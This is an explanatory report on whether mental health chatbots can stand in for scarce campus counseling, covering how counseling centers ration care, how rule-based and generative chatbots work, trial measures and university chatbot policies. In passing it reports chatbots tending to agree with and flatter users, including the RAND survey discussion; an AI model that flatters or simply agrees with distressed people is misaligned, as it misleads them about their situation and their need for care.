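# Chatbots as substitutes for scarce campus counseling services

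## What campus counseling centers do and what a mental health chatbot is

A campus counseling center is the university office where licensed staff give students short-term therapy, crisis help and referrals to care elsewhere. In the United States the service is usually free. Of the 778 institutions described in the Center for Collegiate Mental Health's *2025 Annual Report*, 93.7% charge students nothing for individual counseling. A mental health chatbot is a computer program that converses with people, mostly by text, and is meant to ease their distress or teach them ways to manage it. Some universities now offer students a chatbot alongside counseling, and many more students turn to ChatGPT and similar products on their own.

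### A student's path through a counseling center

Centers differ in how they receive a new student. Bruns, LeViness and colleagues collected answers from 488 center directors, nearly all of them in the United States, for *Annual Survey for Reporting Period July 1, 2024 through June 30, 2025*. Most centers schedule the first contact, while 22.7% see students on a drop-in or same-day basis. At 59.2% of centers, the first contact involves some form of triage, which means deciding what kind of help a student needs and how urgently. The University of Wisconsin–Madison calls this step an "Access Appointment". It lasts about 20 minutes and usually takes place by phone, according to *Share these UHS mental health services with students*, a campus notice from eCALS. In this appointment, which comes before any therapy, a professional checks whether the student is safe and works out with them which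 service fits.

An intake is a longer appointment. The Center for Collegiate Mental Health uses the term for a first appointment to gather detailed information. At 64.8% of its member centers, the first clinical contact is usually a full assessment of 45 to 60 minutes. Students typically fill in questionnaires about their history and recent symptoms, and the clinician then records their apparent concerns. Clinicians noted anxiety in 64.9% of clients in 2024–2025, more often than any other concern.

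Many students then move on to individual therapy, which is short. UW-Madison University Health Services considers 10 sessions in a calendar year, and 20 over a degree, to be a full course. WashU's *Brief therapy model* sets the limit at nine free individual or couples appointments per academic year. These limits are more flexible than they seem. About a third of the centers in the national data have a session limit, but an earlier survey by the directors' association, AUCCCD, found that only 0.6% enforce a hard cap, and UW-Madison lets clinicians recommend additional sessions.

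Most students never come near the session limit. Among 153,253 clients, the Center for Collegiate Mental Health found a mean of 5.77 appointments of any kind in the year and a median of four, and the most common number was one. A fifth of clients accounted for 56% of all appointments. When clinicians gave reasons for closing a case, they cited the end of the academic term in 44.1% of closures, a client not returning for the last appointment in 25.8%, and completed treatment goals in 20.3%. They could choose more than one reason. Campus counseling therefore often consists of a few appointments that stop when the term ends, and a chatbot's results should be compared with that rather than with a year of weekly psychotherapy.

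Group therapy lets one or two clinicians see several students at once. About 71% of the centers that Bruns and colleagues surveyed offer it. One university's counseling page, *Frequently Asked Questions*, lists the usual group size as five to ten students and recommends groups especially for interpersonal problems. Group sessions generally do not count toward a student's session limit, and at Wisconsin and Washington University, students can continue in groups after their individual sessions run out.

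Some students leave the center's care early because short-term therapy does not suit them. The JMU Counseling Center, at James Madison University in Virginia, refers out students who need therapy more than once a week or over several semesters, and also those with psychotic symptoms, long-standing eating disorders, serious drug or alcohol problems or chronic suicidality. Staff help students find a provider, but students have to make the call themselves and often have to pay for off-campus care. The students whom centers refer out therefore include many of the most seriously ill, which matters when people propose a chatbot for those whom the center "cannot see".

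Crisis appointments are separate from this sequence and are for students with, for example, thoughts of suicide or a recent sexual assault. Students can normally still have one after they have used up all their sessions or the center has dropped them for missing appointments. Bruns and colleagues report that centers that count crisis appointments gave an average of 156 in 2024–2025, to about 114 students per center. Large universities see far more. UCF Counseling & Psychological Services (2025), at the University of Central Florida, recorded 1,882 crisis-related appointments and 388 calls to its after-hours line. Crisis work makes up only 1.5% to 3.9% of a center's appointments on average, but a single case can disrupt a whole day's schedule.

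Two-thirds of counseling centers hire an outside company to answer students in crisis after hours, and about 41% rely on community crisis lines, with some using both. A student who wants to talk to a person at two in the morning will usually reach a trained stranger by phone rather than a counselor they know.

### How a chatbot answers

Im and Woo (2025), in *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, trace mental health chatbots back to ELIZA, a scripted program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s that mostly turned the user's own statements back into replies. Present-day chatbots fall into two main types, which handle a student's message such as "I failed my midterm and can't sleep" differently.

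A rule-based chatbot selects from replies that people wrote in advance. Its developers arrange the replies in a decision tree, a branching set of if-then steps, and the program searches each message for words that match a branch. If a student writes about failing a midterm and being unable to sleep, "sleep" might match. The student would then get a stock line of sympathy about a bad night, followed by buttons offering a breathing exercise or a short lesson on sleep habits. The reply would not address the midterm unless someone had written a branch for failed exams. If the student instead typed "I've been staring at the ceiling since Tuesday", the program might find no match and return a general phrase of comfort.

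The best-known program of this type was Woebot. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) describes how each conversation opened with a question about what the student was doing and another about mood, which the student could answer with a word or an emoji. Woebot used natural language processing at certain points in its decision tree, but only to select the next branch. Its introductory message compared the program to a "choose your own adventure self-help book", which describes the whole type fairly well. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots in Alleviating Symptoms*, a systematic review, lists misread messages, repetition and generic comfort as the usual complaints.

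A generative chatbot composes each reply afresh instead of choosing from a stock of finished ones. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce a plausible continuation of whatever it receives. The model bases its reply on the student's message, the earlier conversation and the developer's standing instructions, and it may answer the same message differently the next day. For the same student, it might connect the two halves of the message and ask whether they lie awake going over the exam. If the student then mentions another test on Thursday, the next reply can take that into account.

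A clinician can review every sentence a rule-based chatbot can display before students use it, but the flexibility of a generative chatbot makes this impossible. Im and Woo therefore call for strict safeguards against false or invented statements in generative programs. Many developers now combine the two methods. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, call a chatbot hybrid when it combines scripted therapeutic modules with generative or other language-processing components. Golden and Aboujaoude (2026) note in *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* that Wysa, which began as a rule-based program, now uses generative technology within a fixed framework. Woebot's makers withdrew their app in 2025. Much of the older research therefore concerns a type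 of program that students are less and less likely to use.

Both types borrow most of their content from cognitive behavioral therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on the thoughts and habits that keep distress going. Its central technique is cognitive restructuring. The student with the failed midterm may think, "I'm going to flunk out." A therapist or chatbot asks the student to write the thought down, list the evidence for and against it, and replace it with something more accurate, such as "I failed one exam that counts for a quarter of the grade." A second technique, behavioral activation, addresses how low mood makes people withdraw, which lowers their mood further. The student picks a small, specific activity, such as a walk with a roommate at four tomorrow, and does it whether or not they feel like it. Chatbots also teach breathing and relaxation exercises and keep a daily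 record of mood. CBT was an obvious choice for automation partly because none of this requires a deep understanding of the person, and self-help books had already taught it for decades.

### Purpose-built chatbots, general-purpose chatbots and remote human help

A purpose-built chatbot, such as Wysa, Wayhaven or Kai, is designed for mental health support. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, is made for any use, and a student may use the same one for chemistry homework and for talking about a sleepless night. Purpose-built chatbots can be rule-based, as Woebot was, or generative, like Wayhaven, which shares its basic technology with ChatGPT.

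The makers of purpose-built chatbots add structure and limits. *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness* (Reyes-Portillo, So and colleagues, 2025) describes a session with one such chatbot, Wayhaven. Some of the paper's authors work for the company that makes it. The student chooses one of four "coach" characters, then names a concern and a goal. The chatbot offers a technique, takes the student through it, helps them draw up a plan and closes with a summary. It can also refer to the student's own campus, including the counseling center. Users learn when they sign up that they will be talking to an AI and that it is no substitute for professional care, and a button on every screen connects them to a national crisis line. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't follow this sequence unless the student asks for it, and it has no link to their university.

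General-purpose chatbots nonetheless have the larger audience. According to the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), millions of people worldwide now turn to them and to wellness apps for unmet mental health needs. The advisory points to loneliness, a shortage of providers, the many people without adequate insurance and the programs' low cost.

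Two other services look like chatbots on a phone but involve people. The first, teletherapy, is remote treatment by a licensed human. UW-Madison University Health Services' *On-Demand Mental Health Resources* directs students to an outside company, Uwill, whose licensed professionals hold sessions by video, phone, chat and message. The second is self-help software with a human coach, in which the lessons are automatic but a person tracks the student's progress and offers guidance. Im and Woo excluded such programs from their review if a human gave coaching or made treatment decisions in real time. Including them would have made it impossible to tell whether the software or the coach had helped.

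### How researchers measure the effect

Most chatbot studies rely on two short questionnaires. The PHQ-9 measures how often a person has been bothered by nine symptoms of depression, such as poor sleep, over the past two weeks. Each answer is scored from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total between 0 and 27. The GAD-7 does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety, with a maximum of 21. On both, higher scores mean worse symptoms, and researchers often use 10 as the cutoff for clinical concern. Some studies use the PHQ-8, which leaves out the ninth question, about thoughts of death or self-harm.

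A score is not a diagnosis, because a student who has slept badly since a failed exam will score higher for a week or two without having a depressive illness. The questionnaires also depend on their fixed wording, and Golden and Aboujaoude warn that scores may not be comparable when a generative chatbot rephrases the questions.

A falling symptom score does not prove that a chatbot worked. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better three weeks later whatever they did. Reyes-Portillo and colleagues followed 50 Wayhaven users for a week and saw symptoms drop, but without a comparison group they could not separate the chatbot's effect from ordinary recovery. A randomized trial addresses this problem by assigning treatments by chance, as in the 2017 Woebot trial, where a computer drew a random number for each student. With enough participants, the groups start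 out much alike, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment.

A trial's comparator is whatever the comparison group receives, and it determines what question the trial can answer. Students on a waiting list get no treatment in the meantime, so a trial in which a chatbot outperforms a waiting list shows only that the chatbot works better than waiting without treatment. Part of its advantage may come from students' expectation of help. An e-book is a somewhat harder test, and human therapy is a much harder one. For this reason, Shao and colleagues do not average trials against waiting lists or reading material together with trials against another chatbot.

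Effect size puts the results of different trials on one scale. Imagine that 100 students use a chatbot while 100 wait, and that after a month the chatbot group averages 11 on the PHQ-9 and the waiting group 13. Scores in each group have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 5 points. The effect size, written *d*, is the difference between the averages divided by that spread:

*d* = (13 − 11) / 5 = 0.4

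By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one, so this would fall a little short of medium. Many reviews report *g*, the same quantity corrected for small samples, and some add a minus sign to show that symptoms went down. The two points in the example amount to one step of improvement on two of the nine questions. The average chatbot user is still above the cutoff of 10, so a real effect can still leave a student in need of a counselor.

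A university that is considering a chatbot, or whose students already use one, faces four questions. Does the chatbot work, and compared with what? Is it safe in a crisis, such as when a student writes about suicide while the counseling center is closed? If it fails that student, is the university responsible, or the company that made it, or perhaps no one if the student found it alone? And does it replace human counseling, because students seek less of it or universities pay for less, or does it reach students whom no counselor would have seen?

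## What exactly is scarce

People who call campus counseling scarce may mean any of five things. The center may have too few counselor hours for the students who come, take too long to offer a first appointment, or be closed when a student wants to talk. It may have nobody who speaks a student's first language or treats their particular problem. Many distressed students never ask for help, which reflects unwillingness more than a lack of counseling. Hiring more counselors would ease the first two shortages but do little for students who don't seek help. A chatbot's usefulness varies just as much by shortage.

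### Need, demand and use

In this report, need is the number of students whose distress calls for some kind of help, demand is the number who ask for it, and use is the number who attend. These numbers differ widely, and people arguing about a campus "crisis" often confuse them.

Estimates of need come mainly from the Healthy Minds Study, a yearly web survey of American students. *Student Mental Health Improving, but Slowly* (Whitford, 2026) reports the 2025–26 results, from 67,477 students at 107 institutions. The share with symptoms of depression fell from 37% to 34% in a year, and the share with symptoms of anxiety fell from 32% to 30%. Suicidal thoughts barely changed, from 11% to 10%. The depression rate peaked at 44% in 2022, according to Boston University (2025), whose researchers help run the survey. It had risen from about 25% in 2015–16, and roughly half of that rise has since reversed.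 The longer trend is still upward. *Study Finds Depression, Suicidal Ideation Among College Students Increased* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2026) describes an analysis of more than 560,000 students in which depression symptoms rose over 15 years, most steeply among women, minorities and students short of money.

In LearningWell's *A Promising Trend*, a researcher on the Healthy Minds team says that not every student with symptoms needs a therapist and that many would benefit from peer groups, apps or mindfulness programs. In the Healthy Minds Network's *2023-2024 Data Report* (2024), however, 65% of students agreed at least somewhat that they had needed help with an emotional problem in the past year.

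*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a trial of a wellness app called Flourish, cites the 2024–25 survey for an even higher figure, that 76% of students currently need help. That is probably too high. The 2023–24 report has a similar figure, 78%, for students who need help now, which can't be right if only 65% of the same students needed help at any time in the past year. Most likely only some students, perhaps those who had already reported a problem, answered the question about current need.

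Use of counseling is much lower. In 2023–24, 36% of students had received counseling or therapy from a health professional, on campus or elsewhere, in the past year, as had 46% of those who screened positive for depression or anxiety. Campus centers see only some of the students who get care. Bruns and colleagues put the average share of students who used their center at 11.1% in 2024–25.

Many students with symptoms go without help, and a shortage of appointments is one of several obstacles, though not the largest. The Healthy Minds Network asked students what had caused them to get less help than they otherwise would have, and let them choose several answers. The most common obstacle was lack of time (24%), followed by cost (22%) and a preference for coping alone or with family and friends (19%). Another 14% were not sure where to go. Only 9% had trouble finding an available appointment,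 but that is still a lot of students when centers see 11% of the campus in a year.

These percentages are uncertain because only 9% of the students invited in 2023–24 responded. MHEC's *Treatment Barriers*, a summary of Midwestern results, adds that institutions choose whether to take part, so the results describe the participating campuses rather than the whole country.

Demand is no longer rising at every center. The familiar account of students overwhelming their counselors best fits the early 2010s. The Center for Collegiate Mental Health found that use of counseling centers grew by 30% to 40% between 2009 and 2015, while enrollment grew by 5%. In 2024–25, according to Bruns and colleagues, 48.9% of directors outside community colleges reported more demand than the year before and 46.1% reported less. The share of students using their center has gradually fallen from 13.0% in 2019–20.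 Yet 80.8% of directors said they had difficulty meeting demand, and more than half said their centers gave more appointments than the year before. Evidently, a center that was already full can struggle even when the number of students it sees stays flat.

Nearly all these institutions are American, so the figures may not apply in a country such as South Africa, where the University of the Western Cape has a waiting list for counseling.

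### Counselor hours

The usual measure of how full a center is comes from the Center for Collegiate Mental Health and is called the Clinical Load Index, or CLI. It is the number of clients per "standardized counselor" per year. Center for Collegiate Mental Health's *CLI Report* defines this counselor as someone who works a 40-hour week, 24 hours of it with clients. The calculation takes two numbers from the same academic year:

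CLI = students who attended at least one appointment / (weekly clinical hours / 24)

A center that saw 930 students in a year and has 240 clinical hours in a typical busy week has the equivalent of ten standardized counselors and a CLI of 93. The mean for the 676 centers in the 2024–25 data was also 93. The median was 87.5, and the range was 15 to 314, so a counselor at the most heavily loaded center had about twenty times the yearly caseload of one at the least loaded. The Center for Collegiate Mental Health calls anything below 55 low and anything above 130 high, and says that the average is not a recommended staffing level. In the directors' own survey, the average was 94.5, down from 99.4 the year before. The average for community colleges was 111.2, slightly up.

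The Center for Collegiate Mental Health's *Clinical Capacity definition* counts the hours that everyone at a center, trainees included, has available for individual, group, triage or crisis appointments. It leaves out supervision, paperwork, meetings, outreach and psychiatry. It also assumes a fully staffed center, so it overstates the hours available at many centers. Bruns and colleagues report that 25.2% of clinical positions turned over in 2024–25 and that fewer than half of centers are fully staffed all year. Low pay was the most common main reason for leaving. Vacancies for psychologists with doctorates drew an average of 2.4 applicants each, so a center with money for a new post can't always fill it.

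The index also counts only students who use the center. It leaves out those who never called and those who gave up when they saw how far off the first free slot was. A center could therefore have a moderate CLI on a campus with much untreated distress.

High caseloads go with worse treatment. In earlier reports, the Center for Collegiate Mental Health found that students at centers with a higher CLI had fewer appointments, further apart, and improved less in depression, anxiety and general distress. Students with recent serious suicidal thoughts also received less treatment at these centers, which suggests that crowded centers don't manage to protect care for the most urgent cases. This evidence is correlational, and a university that underfunds counseling may differ in other ways that affect students' recovery, but having fewer sessions is a likely reason these students improved less.

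Most rationing takes this form. In the survey by Bruns and colleagues, 57% of directors said they manage demand by scheduling most or all appointments every other week, and only 28.1% had set up a waiting list. The shortage of hours is therefore easy to miss from outside, because the affected students are already in treatment but get less of it.

Some of the scarce hours go to waste. Of the 1,114,255 appointments in the Center for Collegiate Mental Health data, students attended 75.3%. They did not show up for 7.3% and canceled another 2.1% late, together about 105,000 appointments. At just under six appointments per client, those slots could have served some 18,000 more students, though centers surely refilled a few and counselors used others to catch up on notes. Students attended 86.5% of brief screenings and walk-in visits but only 73.5% of individual therapy sessions. Reminders and same-day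 slots might recover some capacity without new therapy technology.

A chatbot does not add counselor hours. It can relieve this shortage only if students use it in place of sessions they would otherwise have attended, or if practicing with it between sessions lets them finish counseling sooner.

### The wait for a first appointment

American students get a first appointment sooner than one might expect from talk of waiting lists. Among 108,500 students in the Center for Collegiate Mental Health data, the average wait was 5.9 calendar days for an intake and about two days for a brief screening. About 34% had their first appointment on the day they booked it, and 83% had it within a week. The directors surveyed by Bruns and colleagues reported an average wait of 7.9 calendar days for a first therapy session.

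The Center for Collegiate Mental Health measures both averages from when a student schedules the appointment and includes only students who attended. This leaves out any time spent on a list before a slot opened, as well as everyone who dropped out before the appointment. A yearly average also hides the busy weeks, when centers with high caseloads are more likely to run out of openings.

Centers have achieved this speed partly by shifting resources away from routine treatment. Between 2010 and 2016, the resources they devoted to rapid access rose by 28% on average, while those for routine treatment fell by 7.6%. The Center for Collegiate Mental Health later compared centers where clinicians had to take new clients whether or not they had room with centers that assigned a student to a counselor only when one had an opening. Students at the centers that waited for an opening had more sessions,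 closer together, and their symptoms fell further. A center may therefore have a waiting list because it is treating its current clients properly, and a center without one may still have too few staff.

Chatbots reply in seconds, at any point in the queue. They can give a student something to do in the six days before an intake and, perhaps more usefully, in the two weeks between sessions. They do not replace the safety check at the first appointment, and they may make the wait for it more bearable without shortening it.

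Students on the "waiting list" in a chatbot trial are usually waiting for the app, not for counseling. In the trial by Cachia and colleagues, the comparison group went six weeks without the Flourish app but kept whatever support their college already offered, so any of them could have gone to the counseling center in the meantime. Such a trial cannot show how using a chatbot compares with waiting in a counseling center's queue.

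### Help at night

Most centers already cover overnight emergencies through the outside companies and crisis lines described earlier. Bruns and colleagues found that 63.5% of centers outside community colleges now pay an outside company for at least one routine service, up more than ten percentage points from a year earlier. Of the centers with contracts, 94% buy crisis support, 84.7% buy individual therapy and 72.5% buy self-help content.

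The remaining gap affects students who are awake at two in the morning, upset about something like a breakup, and do not consider it an emergency. Many of them would feel foolish calling a crisis line. A chatbot suits this situation better than any other on the list, because the alternative is often a search engine or nothing. It is hard to say how many students this affects, since the national figures do not record what time of day students want help.

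Directors' experience with remote services suggests that students won't necessarily use a service just because it is available. About 63% of directors who buy remote crisis services said students used them as much as they had hoped or more, and the results for psychiatry were similar. For every other type of service, including therapy and self-help content, between 60.9% and 83.1% of directors said students used it less than they had hoped. A university that licenses a chatbot for overnight support might also find that students use it less than expected.

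### Suitable help

Even students who can get an appointment may not find the right person to help them. In the 2023–24 survey by the Healthy Minds Network, 8% said they had received less help because the people providing it "don't understand me", nearly as many as had trouble finding an appointment. In the directors' survey, 35.6% of campuses have no psychiatric services. According to Whitford, 28% of students report symptoms of disordered eating, but a center may refer the more serious cases elsewhere, as James Madison University's does.

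A chatbot could help most with language. Generative chatbots can converse in many languages, and few centers could hire counselors for all of them. But a chatbot fluent in a student's language may still give advice that does not fit the student's family or religion, and a student who feels that counselors do not understand people like them may not feel better understood by a program.

Chatbots are unlikely to substitute for specialist care. They cannot prescribe antidepressants or monitor the physical effects of starvation. Most purpose-built chatbots teach CBT exercises for low mood and worry, problems that counseling centers already treat every day, so the help they provide most readily is the least scarce kind.

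### Willingness to ask

Stigma is an obstacle to counseling, but students overestimate it. In 2023–24, 41% agreed that most people would think less of someone who had received mental health treatment, but only 7% said they would do so themselves. Whitford reports that stigma has since declined. Most students who reach a counseling center have overcome this obstacle before, since 64.4% of clients in the Center for Collegiate Mental Health data had already had counseling, the highest share since 2012. Students who have never spoken to anyone are presumably common among those the centers do not see.

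In principle a chatbot should appeal to students who don't seek counseling. It requires no phone call or explanation to a receptionist, and it takes little time, which matters if lack of time is the most common obstacle. Students in the Flourish trial used the app for roughly 5 to 20 minutes a week and opened it on about three and a half days a week, though the researchers had asked for only two. Cachia and colleagues, two of whom work for the app's maker, take this as a sign of its appeal. But these students had volunteered for a study of a well-being app, so we can learn little from them about students who avoid anything to do with mental health.

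If a chatbot attracts students who are reluctant to seek counseling, it may satisfy them, or it may persuade them that their problem deserves a counselor. The second result is good for the student but adds to the demand for counselor hours.

### What a chatbot does to a waiting list

A hypothetical center with eight counselors, each with 20 client hours a week, can offer 160 hours a week. Forty new students arrive every week and need five one-hour sessions each, which comes to 200 hours. The center has room for only 32 of them, so the waiting list grows by 8 students a week. After a 15-week semester, 120 students are waiting, and the last to join faces a wait of nearly four weeks.

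If a chatbot diverts a fifth of the newcomers, 32 remain, and they need exactly 160 hours. The list stops growing but doesn't shrink, so anyone already on it still has to wait.

This result assumes that the diverted students would have needed five sessions each, like everyone else, but the students a chatbot satisfies are likely to be the milder cases. Many clients at real centers come only once. If the eight diverted students would have used only two sessions each, the chatbot saves 16 hours a week instead of 40. The other 32 students still need 184 hours, and the list grows by about four a week, so diverting a fifth of the students removes about half of the problem.

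If the chatbot diverts nobody but prompts 10% more students to seek counseling, 44 arrive each week. The center still has room for 32, so the waiting list grows by 12 a week, 50% faster than before. If the chatbot also diverts a fifth of the 44, about 35 remain and the list grows by roughly three a week. The chatbot would have to divert 12 of the 44, or 27%, to keep the list from growing.

The center could also stop the waiting list growing without any software, by cutting treatment from five sessions to four. Forty students would then need 160 hours, and the list would stabilize at once. Many real centers do something similar when they move students to appointments every other week, and research on caseloads suggests that students recover more slowly as a result. The length of the list is therefore a poor measure of whether a chatbot has helped. The list also grows if four more distressed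 students a week ask for counseling, even though those students were already in distress before they asked.

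## Chatbots that universities provide and chatbots that students find themselves

American universities have licensed mental health chatbots, built their own, advised students against using AI for emotional support, and given AI tools to counselors rather than students. Many students already have a chatbot, whatever their university does. In most recent surveys, about a fifth to a third of respondents say they use AI for their mental health.

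### Licensing a chatbot

The University of Houston licenses Wayhaven, an AI coach that students can open at any hour, as an app or on the university's wellness website. According to Schafler's *University Launches Wayhaven AI Coach to Complement Other Wellness Systems, Human Support*, it can refer them to resources including a peer-support community, a self-help program, the counseling center's 24-hour crisis line and the national 988 lifeline. The university presents Wayhaven as a complement to its licensed clinicians. Winston Liaw, a clinical professor at the university's medical college, said AI can offer reassurance and guidance in simple situations, but that students should not use it in high-risk ones or in place of professional care.

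The same fall, Houston placed three more counselors in its engineering, business and science colleges and planned a crisis team of licensed clinicians to work with the campus police on after-hours calls. The chatbot evidently did not stop the university from hiring, though nobody outside the budget discussions can know whether the university would have hired more staff without it.

Houston announced all this at the launch, before there were any users to count. Some user figures exist for Furman University, a liberal arts university in South Carolina with about 2,550 students. *Furman offers AI wellness coach to help navigate on-campus resources* (Dominguez, 2025) reports that the university's version of Wayhaven, the Paladin AI coach, helps students navigate campus services and does not offer clinical or therapeutic advice. The university introduced it to new students at orientation and in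 a first-year course.

In *Use of a Tailored AI Support App and Students' Feelings of Connection*, Holt, Davidson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 74 first-year volunteers from one small campus in fall 2025. About 8% used the app, Wayhaven, a few times a month or more, and 75% rarely or never did. By contrast, 53% used ChatGPT, Gemini or similar programs at least occasionally, for any purpose. Of those who rated Wayhaven's usefulness, 18% called it useful, 26% called it not useful and the rest were neutral. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and came from a single campus, but they fit what counseling directors told Bruns and colleagues, that students mostly use purchased self-help content less than the directors had hoped.

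Bentley University, in Massachusetts, ran one of the first university pilots of a generative mental health chatbot. Peter Forkner, who oversaw the pilot as director of the counseling center, now lectures on the subject. Harvard GSAS's *The Therapist in Your Pocket* reports one of his talks. Forkner thinks purpose-built chatbots can help with mild and moderate problems. He is less sure that an anxious student should turn to one right away, because students also need practice tolerating discomfort and relying on friends.

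Universities that license these products are careful to say that a chatbot is no substitute for therapy. Houston gives this assurance, and the Butler Collegian's *Butler partners with free AI wellness coach Wayhaven* includes it too. The distinction is harder for students to see, because a program that takes someone through a coping technique and then helps them draw up a plan does some of what counselors do.

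### Building one

Dartmouth College is building its own chatbot, Evergreen, which it announced in October 2025. *Announcing Evergreen, an AI Tool for Student Well-Being* describes an app that helps students with goals such as managing their time or making friends, and can draw on whatever data they agree to share, including heart rate, class schedule and phone habits. If a student wants to control anxiety, a display might show their heart rate rising while the chatbot suggests a breathing exercise.

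In the first version of Dartmouth's app, a chatbot named Evie leads students through scripted modules on topics such as sleep, nutrition and exercise. Student employees draft the dialogues, and experts review them. A generative version was to enter testing at the end of 2026, but LearningWell's *Digital Wellbeing at Dartmouth* gives 2027 as the likely start. The developers do not intend the generative version to treat anyone. Michael Heinz, a psychiatrist on the project, said the app should recognize a serious problem and direct the student to Dartmouth's human services.

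Evergreen.AI has a budget of $16.5 million. According to The Dartmouth's *Parent and alumni donations have raised $5 million for Evergreen.AI* (2025), $7.5 million is for the first two years and $9 million is for finishing the app and expanding it to other campuses. All the money comes from donations, which had reached about $7 million by mid-2026. Roughly 60% of the first $5 million went to undergraduate jobs at $16.25 an hour. Another large share paid for servers on campus, so that no outside company handles students' data.

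Dartmouth plans to test Evergreen more thoroughly than most universities test the chatbots they license. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth research group in charge, will try the scripted version on 10 to 15 students and then run a randomized trial with 198. A study of the generative version will involve 600. By mid-2026, only the first group, of 15 students, had started. Houston's students could already use a product whose published evidence included a one-week trial of 50 students with no comparison group. The drawback of Dartmouth's caution is that a student who arrived when the project began may graduate before the generative version is ready.

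Many students do not want a chatbot from their university. The Dartmouth's *Senators express ‘concern’ about Evergreen.AI in DSG meeting* (2025) reports that every student senator who spoke about Evergreen, Dartmouth's chatbot, at a November 2025 meeting raised concerns. Jude Poirier called it "dystopian" to spend $15 million on a chatbot when a million dollars a year could pay for therapists. Another speaker described Evergreen as a replacement for the psychologists Dartmouth lacks. A college spokesperson replied that Evergreen "is not AI therapy" and does not replace any existing service.

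Evergreen's full budget would cover Poirier's million dollars a year for about sixteen years. But Dartmouth had raised less than a third of that budget, and it could not simply have moved the money into salaries because donors gave it for Evergreen. It could have asked the same parents and alumni to pay for counselors instead, and Trace Ribble, another senator, has argued in the student newspaper that in-person care would be a better use of the funds. The college's reply also does not address the possibility that Evergreen will make it easier to put off hiring another counselor, even if it replaces no existing one. In The Dartmouth's *World's first campus wellness AI under development at Dartmouth* (2025), Keene Dampal, a student who works on the project, described it more as the critics do than as the spokesperson does, calling it a kind of "first aid" for those who cannot get professional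 help.

### Advising against AI, or keeping it for staff

In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Counseling and Mental Health Support*, the University of Texas at Austin tells students not to use AI for counseling or emotional support. It says that chatbots cannot assess risk or respond to an emergency, tend to agree with the user, and do not have to keep conversations confidential as a licensed provider does. The university accepts AI for small everyday tasks, such as suggesting journaling prompts, finding a fitness class or recommending a recipe.

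Austin also lists human alternatives. Besides the counseling center and its crisis line, students have free access to TimelyCare, a company that provides emotional support at any hour and scheduled counseling in more than 240 languages. This weakens two of the better arguments for a campus chatbot, that counselors are unavailable at night and that few of them speak languages such as Tamil. TimelyCare is less useful to a student who doesn't want to talk to a person.

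The advice may be hard to follow. The rules allow a student to ask ChatGPT for a journaling prompt after a breakup, but not to type in the journal entry. Other universities have settled for telling students how to use chatbots carefully. Bath has published guidance on what to consider before using one and when to seek further help. Harvard's counseling staff suggest using AI to find words for a problem before taking it to a friend or therapist, and watching for signs that AI is starting to replace them. According to Harvard GSAS, Forkner thinks universities long ago lost the chance to keep students away from AI.

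The University of Texas at Arlington gives AI only to counselors, through a tool called Lucy, so a trained person, rather than the student, judges whether its replies are sound. This is the only one of the four policies aimed at counselors, whose hours are scarce, and it could give them more time for counseling if the software shortened their paperwork. It doesn't provide help overnight or reach students who will never make an appointment.

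A chatbot can also reach students through a health service's contractor. Harvard University Health Services uses TimelyCare for remote therapy, and TimelyCare is introducing a chatbot called TimelyPulse, with safety limits and referrals back to Harvard's counselors for students who need to see someone. Harvard GSAS cites students' use of AI to rehearse difficult conversations as one reason for the product. Austin relies on the same company as an alternative to chatbots, while Harvard's service from it will include one. A university that advises against AI therefore has reason to check whether its contractors are introducing chatbots.

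### What students do unprompted

Researchers at the University of Bath in England invited every student there to take a survey. Of the 2,020 who responded, 25.1% had used generative AI for mental health support in the past six months (Times Higher Education, *One in four students turn to AI chatbots for mental health help*, 2026). *One in four students use AI for mental health support* (Waterman, 2026) reports that 8.6% saw the AI as a personal therapist or coach. Among students with very low wellbeing, more than a third had used AI for support.

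University of Bath's *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support* (2026) acknowledges as a limitation that only 9.1% of the students invited responded. With 2,020 respondents, the number invited must have been around 22,000. A quarter of the respondents is about 507 people, so the survey strictly establishes only that at least 2.3% of Bath's students use AI for mental health support. The true share is surely much higher, but students with something to say about AI and mental health were probably more likely to respond, and one university cannot represent the whole UK.

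The research firm Cibyl ran a larger British survey, with 4,637 respondents. A third said they use an AI tool to help manage their mental health, but only 18% named a chatbot as one of the places they turned to when struggling, according to Wonkhe's *Students are turning to chatbots for mental health support* (2026). The same people answered both questions, so wording alone can nearly double the figure. Cibyl also found that fewer respondents than in 2021 turn to friends, family or university medical teams, but the sample has changed too much to attribute this to chatbots. In a single year, recent graduates went from 6% of respondents to 20%, and people over 25 from about a quarter to nearly half.

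*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey for the research organization RAND of a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in the United States. It found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. Almost the same share, 19.8%, had received counseling from a professional, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026). Of those who had used chatbots for advice, 63% had told nobody. About 92% of them found the advice at least somewhat helpful, though the researchers suspect that chatbots' tendency to flatter users accounts for some of this.

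The median respondent was 17, so these figures do not describe college students. The odds of using a chatbot were 3.65 times as high at ages 18 to 21 as at ages 12 to 14, so the rate among college-age people is probably above 19%. The sample was also fairly small, with a completion rate of 58.4%, and the researchers warned that people who did not respond may differ from those who did, according to Advisory Board (2026).

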